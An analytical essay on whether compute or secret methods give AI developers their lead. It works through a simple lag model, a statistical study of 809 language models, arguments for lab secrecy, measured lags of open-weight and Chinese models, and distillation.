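The similar publication dates of RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 are poor evidence of independent discovery, because Baker's group was openly following DeepMind's work. Compute does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Epoch AI puts the training compute of RoseTTAFold at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP and that of AlphaFold 2 at 3 × 10^21. The RoseTTAFold figure appears to leave out the specialized matrix units on the graphics processors that Baker's group used. Including them could raise it about fourfold, above AlphaFold 2's total. Either way, a university group could obtain compute on the same order as DeepMind's.

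After CASP14, the group knew that a large improvement was possible and roughly where to look for it. With that knowledge, it recovered much of the improvement in seven months. The remaining ten-point gap was probably due in part to techniques DeepMind had not yet disclosed. A demonstration and an outline therefore shorten the search for a method, but a developer that withholds the details keeps a real advantage.

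### Observations that would separate the causes

If a group has ample compute but moves only after another group shows that an idea works, that is evidence against compute as the trigger. Google before GPT-3 comes close to this. DeepMind is a less clear case, because it had begun work on larger language models before the GPT-3 paper, and that work then gained support. Release dates aren't enough to classify such cases, because that depends on when a project started and when management gave it serious resources.

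The speed of a rival's response gives some indication of whether it was working independently, because a rival that matches a result in less time than the work requires must have started beforehand. The South Korean company Naver was the first other developer to publicly announce a model like GPT-3, called HyperCLOVA, a year after the GPT-3 paper. An announcement within two months would have been strong evidence of independent work, since Meta needed 78 days just to train its copy of GPT-3, even with OpenAI's published description and two years of better tools. Rivals' reasoning models arrived much faster relative to the work involved, which suggests that OpenAI's rivals were closer behind in 2024 than in 2020.

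The best evidence for the compute explanation would be groups that arrived at the same idea without any contact. Such cases are hard to find in deep learning, because the leading developers have so much in common and can try each other's products on the day of release. A developer could provide one by releasing dated records of a method it had kept secret until a rival published the same method.

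Cryptography has a case of this kind. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found essentially the method now called RSA, which lets people send encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it classified until 1997, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered it independently in 1977, four years after Cocks. Faster computers had little to do with the timing of either discovery. Both came after someone had described what such a system should do, which James Ellis had done inside GCHQ by 1970 and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did publicly in 1976.

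## Compute and secrecy compared as sources of lead

GCHQ's secret gave it a four-year head start over academic cryptographers. An AI developer can also get ahead by keeping a method secret, or by buying more chips than its rivals. The natural way to compare the two is by how many months of lead each provides.

### A simple model of the lag

The model below is only an illustration and does not come from a published study. Suppose that the leader's training compute grows at a steady rate g, while better methods cut the compute that any given capability requires at a steady rate a. Both are continuous rates, so 4.1-fold growth per year means g = ln 4.1, or about 1.41. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the savings from better methods. A rival has ρ times less compute than the leader and uses methods that are s years old. After t years, their effective compute is proportional to

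leader: e^(gt) × e^(at)

rival: (e^(gt) / ρ) × e^(a(t − s))

Suppose that the rival needs L more years to reach the level the leader has at time t. Setting the rival's effective compute at t + L equal to the leader's at t, and taking logarithms, gives

g(t + L) − ln ρ + a(t + L − s) = gt + at

L = (ln ρ + a × s) / (g + a)

This comparison assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, and that better methods reduce the compute a capability needs by a factor of three each year, the figure Barnett gives. A rival with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the compute then lags by 11 months. A rival with equal compute but year-old methods lags by a little over five months. The second lag is shorter than a year because the rival's compute grows 1.9-fold in that time while its methods improve 1.6-fold, and together these make up the factor of three.

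A tenfold compute deficit therefore costs as much time as ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, years of secrecy. The growth of compute cancels out of this comparison, but the rate at which methods improve matters a great deal:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Lag from ten times less compute | Lag from one year of secrecy | Secrecy equal to tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 3× | 11 months | 5 months | 2.1 years |
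| 5× | 3× | 10 months | 5 months | 2.1 years |
| none | 3× | 25 months | 12 months | 2.1 years |
| 4.1× | 1.8× | 14 months | 4 months | 3.9 years |
| 4.1× | 6× | 9 months | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| 4.1× | 20× | 6 months | 8 months | 0.8 years |

The fivefold figure for compute is from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a range of four- to fivefold. The sixfold figure for methods is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. They also estimate yearly progress at fixed compute as 0.1 to 0.5 units on their capability scale, which works out to about 1.8-fold to 20-fold. At the upper end, less than a year of secrecy would match a tenfold advantage in compute.

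Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Gaps between the largest developers are smaller. A developer with half its rival's compute lags by only 3.3 months, and 7.6 months of secrecy would delay it by the same amount. So compute can easily matter more between compute-rich and compute-poor developers while secrecy matters more among the compute-rich.

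The variable s measures effective secrecy, or how far the rival's methods are behind the leader's overall. If a leader hides methods that account for half of a year's gain (on a logarithmic scale) and publishes the rest, s is half a year. If the rival discovers the hidden methods by itself, s falls to zero, however good the leader's security is. The formula also assumes that more compute can always make up for a missing method. If nobody can reach a capability without the method, each month of secrecy adds a full month to the lead.

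### Rivals on a fixed budget

The model keeps the ratio between the two developers' compute constant, whereas *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) lets it grow. In that paper, a poorer rival's training budget stays at $1,000 while the leader's investment grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The gap in loss widens at first but eventually shrinks, because extra compute brings the leader smaller and smaller improvements.

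The rival's lag in years grows even while the difference in loss shrinks. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the rival's only 3.9-fold, so the rival falls about 11 months further behind every year.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conflict is general. The two developers' models must eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, but they usually do not converge on measures without a limit. In one of the paper's examples, a software engineer checks her coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so she has little reason to pay for the leader's model once both models are nearly always right. Another engineer wants an agent that can work unsupervised for as long as possible, and for him the leader's model will remain better. Whether compute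 gives a lasting lead therefore depends partly on what the user needs.

### How scale-dependent methods change the comparison

The formula treats *a* as progress that comes with time, as researchers find new methods. But the compute-equivalent gain *f(C)* of a scale-dependent method grows with compute, so the method produces further gains after everyone knows about it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute may account for most of the measured progress in methods.

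Suppose that a fraction q of the measured rate a comes from growing compute in this way. The rival then loses twice from having fewer chips, because it also gets less out of the methods. The lag becomes

L = ((1 + q × a/g) × ln ρ + (1 − q) × a × s) / (g + a)

With q at one half, a tenfold compute deficit creates a lag of 15 months instead of 11, and a year of secrecy creates a lag of less than three months instead of five. If q is 1, the whole gain comes from scale, and the compute deficit creates a lag of almost 20 months. Being a year behind on new methods then creates no lag, since there are no new methods to miss.

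Hiding the scale-dependent method itself could give a larger lead than hiding many small improvements, because the advantage grows with the leader's compute budget. In the earlier example, where the new method's exponent is a third larger than the old one's, a rival without the new method needs more compute to match the leader, by a factor that grows as the cube root of the leader's budget. If the budget grows 4.1-fold a year, that factor rises by 60 per cent a year. A rival with the same compute that never learns the method would fall about two months further behind each year, assuming that all other methods are shared and improve threefold a year.

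The effects of compute and secrecy are also hard to separate in practice. A rival with few chips may have older methods because it can run fewer experiments, rather than because the leader keeps its methods secret.

### Evidence from 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two influences statistically. They gathered data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, and 122 came from ten major developers. For each model they calculated training compute with the usual formula and recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with an adjustment for lucky guesses. They then fitted the equation

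ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100 per cent. The period effect is the same for all models released in the same period and represents progress that the whole field shared. There are three periods, each nine months to a year long. The developer effect is the same for all of one developer's models and represents its "secret sauce". The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

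The fitted value of β was 0.789. Ten times more compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. The same number turns the other effects into equivalent amounts of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

The last period has an effect of 0.692 relative to the first, which means a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

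Mertens and colleagues next estimated how much of the variation in performance each term explains. Compute accounts for 32 per cent across all models and 45 per cent among the major developers. Developer effects account for 14 to 18 per cent, or up to 34 per cent when the major developers' models are divided by size. Shared progress explains only 3 to 10 per cent. Model effects account for 32 to 47 per cent, so compute, date and developer leave much of the variation unexplained.

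The best-known result concerns the frontier, meaning the highest-scoring models. According to the study, compute explained 77 per cent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 per cent of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Mertens and colleagues summarise this as 80 to 90 per cent. They also divided the change in log-odds between pairs of models:

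| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (before rounding) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, a roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for more than the entire improvement. The second comparison tracks the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent. Its training compute fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to offsetting that reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute, and that proprietary methods mainly help developers make small, cheap models.

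The developer effects vary widely. The next table converts the study's coefficients into compute factors, measured against a group of small developers.

| Developer | Compute factor | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | yes |
| Microsoft | 61 | yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | yes |
| xAI | 13 | no |
| OpenAI | 10 | no |
| Anthropic | 9 | no |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | yes |
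| Google | 6 | yes |
| Meta | 5 | weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | no |

Models from the same developer also differ in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A developer with one excellent recipe would be unlikely to produce such a spread, although specialised models and errors in the compute estimates would produce one.

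A second test, on difficult mathematics problems, gave similar results. Compute's share at the frontier was 75 per cent at the start and 73 per cent at the end. Shared progress contributed a factor of 11, and the spread between models from the same developer was 186-fold.

### Does compute explain 80 to 90 per cent?

The share of a model's performance attributed to compute depends on where one starts counting. The study's coefficients reproduce both the 77 and the 88 per cent figures if counting starts at 10^18 FLOP, a tiny amount for a language model. Starting at 10^22 FLOP would lower compute's share to about 81 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 52 per cent for Llama 2. The change between the two models doesn't depend on the starting point, so it is the better evidence.

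That change depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate equivalent to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth as much. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute contributed at most 2.2 of the 2.5 points, which is still most of the improvement, and GPT-4.5 looks less inefficient.

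The group repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from such estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and they report that compute is still the main cause of progress at the frontier. However, their figure for DeepSeek-V3's training compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, appears to count all of its 671 billion parameters, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only four times as much as Llama 2 70B. At the study's slope, a fourfold increase adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, but the two models' scores differ by 1.8, so better methods and data would explain most of the improvement. The check depends on this one model. The same correction would make DeepSeek look much more efficient than it does in the table of developers.

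The slope is uncertain for large models. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times more compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. With that slope, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and shared progress amounts to a factor of 51 instead of 7.5. Errors in estimated compute tend to flatten a fitted slope, so these figures may exaggerate the role of methods. But the main result comes from a line that fits hundreds of small models, and the large models seem to follow a different one.

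A fixed developer effect also misses secrets that change over time. If OpenAI was a year ahead in 2023 and level with its rivals in 2025, the equation would assign it one average advantage for the whole period and attribute the rest to the model effects. The estimated shared progress is also uneven, with all of the 7.5-fold gain coming between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. The field is unlikely to have stopped improving in mid-2024, so the mix of models on the leaderboard may have affected the estimate.

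The developer effect also covers more than the term "secret sauce" suggests. Mertens and colleagues say that it includes high-quality datasets, engineering skill and the teacher models used in distillation. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model, then training what was left on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The compute recorded for Minitron covers only those 94 billion tokens. Training the original took several times more compute than training Flan-UL2, the model that Minitron supposedly beat on efficiency. Nvidia's factor of 61 may therefore come partly from compute that the study didn't count.

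The data support almost no firm conclusions about the leading closed developers. OpenAI's estimated factor of 10 has a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.2 to more than 500, so OpenAI could have no secret advantage or an enormous one.

Compute is also partly a result of success. A developer with better methods makes better models, attracts more customers and investors, and can then buy more chips. The equation attributes the resulting improvement to compute, even if the methods came first. It may also attribute to methods some improvement that came from compute, because developers use compute in experiments to find better methods, and the study counts only the compute used to train each model.

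Even if compute explains most progress at the frontier, it may not explain most of the lead. By these estimates, the best models' compute grew by a factor of thousands between 2023 and 2025, so it dominates a comparison across those years. Two leading rivals at the same date differ far less in compute. If OpenAI's factor of 10 and Meta's factor of 5 were accurate, the difference would amount to almost four months of lead under the simple model, slightly more than twice as much compute would give.

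### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The sample of 809 models excludes reasoning models because the group had no data on the compute they use while answering. When the group added the ten it had left out, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on compute. The data end in March 2025, when training models to reason was still spreading.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before, but that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which came out only months earlier. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including programming.

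Epoch AI attributes this to better post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The new reasoning methods improved post-training so much that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train would now cost $20 million to pretrain, with post-training still at $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is rough and depends on the benchmark.

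In the simple model, a method that cuts training compute tenfold gives a developer an 11-month lead over a rival without it, as large as the whole gap between compute-rich and compute-poor developers. But by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's main rivals also had reasoning models. The method greatly reduced the compute needed for training without giving OpenAI a lasting advantage.

Epoch AI estimates from projected spending that OpenAI's research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but this would have required more experiments, more training data and more time than it had. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger training runs once it had solved these problems. OpenAI's example therefore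 doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering, because the size of the final run is a poor measure of how much a developer benefits from its chips.

Epoch AI also notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat its competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If he is right, OpenAI had the larger model but was behind on a task that customers cared about, for some reason other than training compute.

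### The case for secrecy

The best-known argument for protecting methods is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wanted American laboratories to protect both the trained parameters of their models and their "algorithmic secrets" from the Chinese government. He considered protecting the secrets more urgent because laboratories were already developing the methods that far more powerful systems would need.

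Aschenbrenner estimated that methods improve about 3.2-fold a year, with further gains from techniques that bring out abilities a model already has. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, which would make their secrets worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He guessed that American export controls raise Chinese laboratories' compute costs about threefold. He thought it inconsistent to enforce those controls at a large loss to American chip makers while letting equally valuable methods leak.

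He also had an answer to the point that developers' results have mostly followed their spending. Until a couple of years earlier, laboratories had published nearly everything, so everyone had similar methods and spending determined who had the best model. He expected the leading laboratories to pull ahead of the rest once they stopped publishing. A statistical study of models from the open period would miss this effect, and most of the models that Mertens and colleagues studied have open weights.

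His most important claim is that compute cannot replace some methods. He believed that developers would run out of useful text, and that they would then need a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo's learning from self-play, because even far more compute would not produce a better model. If so, the formula in which compute makes up for old methods no longer applies, and a rival without the breakthrough cannot catch up until it finds or steals one. He also thought it quite possible that China could build larger clusters than the United States. Secrecy would then matter even more, because America could no longer rely on having more compute.

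Aschenbrenner believed that laboratories could keep such secrets. Only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the important details of a breakthrough, so the laboratory could vet and monitor them. Quantitative trading firms do something similar. People had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy such a firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead.

The weak point in the argument for secrecy is that the methods would have to stay secret for years. At his rate of progress, a lead worth 10 times the compute requires two years of secrecy, and one worth 100 times requires four. Reinforcement learning was among the breakthroughs he expected. OpenAI announced o1 about three months after his essay and withheld the details, but two Chinese developers had comparable models some four months later. Defenders of secrecy can reply that OpenAI had not adopted the security he recommended.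 However, DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm before o1 appeared, and better security at OpenAI would not have prevented that.

The comparison with trading firms is also imperfect because a trading firm can profit from a strategy without showing it to anyone, whereas an AI developer sells access to its models. Rivals can study how those models behave, learn that a new approach works and train on the models' answers. A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its best models to itself. Acharya and Delaney report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that laboratories increasingly hold models well ahead of those the public can use. Secrecy may therefore be giving them a larger lead than release dates show.

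### How long a secret lasts and what it costs to keep

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. It uses the term "shelf life" for how long a method remains valuable to its owner. A method's shelf life ends when something better replaces it or another group discovers it independently. This can take anywhere from weeks to years, depending on the innovation.

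They found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. A complicated training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but someone could reveal the central idea of the Transformer in a casual conversation. Some methods, such as those behind reasoning models, leave visible signs in a product, while a subtle training trick may leave none. Tricks that outsiders cannot see are therefore the most likely to stay secret for long, even if each is worth less than a new type of model.

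Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also compare stolen methods with stolen parameters. A thief who steals a model's parameters can run it immediately but gains only that model. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Compute and secrecy therefore depend on each other. Theft helps a well-equipped rival most, and a laboratory gains less by hiding a method from a developer that lacks the resources to use it.

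*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and considers further unreported cases likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that protecting methods has probably received less attention than protecting parameters. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the United States Senate that American companies are vulnerable to hackers and insiders. But she added that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their progress came only from theft. Security can slow a rival only to the extent that its progress depends on theft.

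Others doubt that there is much to steal. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company* (2026) argues that AI companies have few valuable secret methods, since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite being trained with less compute and worse data. This is reasonable evidence against a large, lasting gap in methods, but less clear evidence that secrets have no value, because some open-weight developers may have caught up by training on the outputs of closed models.

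Strong secrecy slows the laboratory that practises it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels. At the lower levels, a laboratory limits access to documents and encrypts its devices. At the highest level, which should resist the top operations of the most capable states, researchers work in isolated buildings, cannot work on the protected methods from home and may have to live on site. Teams are also kept separate from each other, so a researcher who wants to know how another team's training recipe responds to different data would not know who works on it. She would have to send a request through an administrator and wait for a summary with the important details removed.

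Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research but thinks that keeping a lead while working at 90 per cent speed is much better than losing it. In the simple model, he is right if the slowdown is that small. Suppose that secrecy puts a rival's methods one year behind, and that the rival then keeps improving them at the old rate. A leader whose research on methods is 10 per cent slower would lose its one-year lead after ten years. If the restrictions slowed that research by half, it would lose the lead after two. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that the strictest measures are expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection justifies the cost.

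## Lead times of compute-rich and compute-poor developers

The lag formula predicts that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods will be about 11 months behind. The closest available tests compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. These categories only roughly match compute-poor and compute-rich developers, because OpenAI and Meta have released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. But most of the best open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, which generally have far less compute than the American leaders.

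### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures the lag between open-weight and closed models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

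To get the four-month figure, Epoch AI found the open-weight model with the highest score so far on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that one. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with the best model of a given date if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

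This test is lenient, since a model that loses 94 per cent of the comparisons still passes. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months.

In Epoch AI's comparison by country, which covers a longer period, the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

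Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. People often run open models on private tests through outside hosting services, which may make the models perform worse and may account for some of the difference between public and private results.

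The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger effect when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. V4 Pro solved 96 or 97 per cent of the problems on three mathematics tests, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

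The British government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can carry out computer attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months for V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. One part of the test has 70 short tasks, and another simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so the upper limit of seven months holds only for GLM-5.2.

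UK AISI warns that one cannot use these results to infer anything about other capabilities, or to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large improvements that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026.

The measured lag for GLM-5.2 depends heavily on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for cyber tasks and for all fields combined. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks.

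| Test of GLM-5.2 | Models it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| All fields together (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |

Most of these recent estimates fall between three and eight months, well short of 11.

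### What the compute gap predicts

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, so at least one of the two spent less than a twentieth of Anthropic's total. With equal methods, a developer with a twentieth of the compute would lag by 14 months. However, these totals include compute for serving customers, and the formula concerns training.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models allow a more direct check. All the scores below come from the same version of its index.

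| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 4 × 10^25, speculative | 142.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
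| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | no estimate | 155.1 |

The updated version of R1 almost matched o1 a little over five months later, with a tenth of the training compute. The estimate of o1's training compute assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. If the true figure were about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, under a third of the estimate, the formula alone would account for the observed lag.

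Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. At 14 points a year, that difference equals another month and a half, so the lag was about seven months. K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute, and the formula predicts a lag of nearly 12 months for that ratio.

The formula can also run backwards, from an observed lag to the compute deficit that would produce it. This gives the size of the saving that a developer with a tenth of the compute must be getting from somewhere else:

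| Observed lag | Compute deficit that would produce it | Saving needed to explain the rest of a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3× | 4.3× |
| 6 months | 3.5× | 2.9× |
| 8 months | 5.3× | 1.9× |
| 11 months | 10× | none |

Part of the discrepancy may come from the assumed rate of progress. If methods improve 20-fold a year, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a tenth of the compute is only about six months behind.

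Part of the shortfall may also come from measuring the lag between public releases, since that lag starts only when the leader releases its model. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, three and a half months before the comparable public model, Claude Fable 5, came out in June. The February version may not have been as good as the one Anthropic announced in April. Adding three and a half months to CAISI's eight would give slightly more than the formula's 11 and account for the whole shortfall, but a four-month lag would rise only to 7.5 months, still well short of 11.

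Another possibility is that compute-poor developers have better methods. They have a strong incentive to save compute and can risk unusual designs on their smaller training runs. But to be only six months behind with a tenth of the compute, their methods would have to be about 11 months ahead of the leader's. Epoch AI doubts that they innovate faster. The leaders can copy anything their rivals publish, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

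OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, is a useful comparison because OpenAI trained it with about as much compute as Chinese developers use. It scored 5 points lower than Alibaba's Qwen3, released less than two weeks earlier. If OpenAI had much better secret methods, they gave it no visible advantage here. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to make a free model as good as possible.

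### Distillation

The main alternative explanation for the short lag is distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs. A developer can gain a capability from a rival model's worked answers without knowing the algorithm or rewards that produced it, and without repeating much of the trial and error behind them. Distillation therefore makes limited compute and rivals' secrecy weaker barriers to catching up.

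It also takes surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, one pass through those tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 32 billion parameters, a five-thousandth of the compute behind R1. The starting models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which had already gone through expensive pretraining. Epoch AI gives these results on a mathematics exam (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

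| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude. On GPQA, the reduction was only severalfold, and the smallest model scored less than half as high as R1. The compute saved on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the savings across a model's full range of abilities.

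The evidence is thinner for broad ability. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but GPT-5 mini scored 4.4 points lower on the capabilities index, equivalent to almost four months of progress at the frontier.

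Epoch AI tentatively guesses from these cases that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but does not close a tenfold gap. A threefold saving in compute would cut the formula's lag from 11 months to just under six, and a fourfold saving would cut it to a little over four. These figures fit the observed lags well, but faster progress in methods or delayed releases would also fit them, so the match is not strong evidence for distillation.

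The formula also becomes misleading if the saving is large. A tenfold saving would bring the lag to zero, but a developer that relies on a rival's answers must wait until it can query the rival's model, then collect the data and train on them. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run typically takes three months, so a follower that is only four months behind has probably done much of the work in advance.

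Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from the outputs of its Claude models. It alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. The analyst Nathan Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. The total would then be 100 billion, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

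Anthropic competes with all three companies, so its allegation needs independent support. DeepSeek has denied deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in its earlier training data. Some analysts have looked for traces of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that models overuse. Their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this method, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

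scaling01 looked for an effect in the rate of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the general advantage of following a known direction, or heavy tuning for the abilities that the index tests. scaling01 had also picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, which makes the acceleration look larger.

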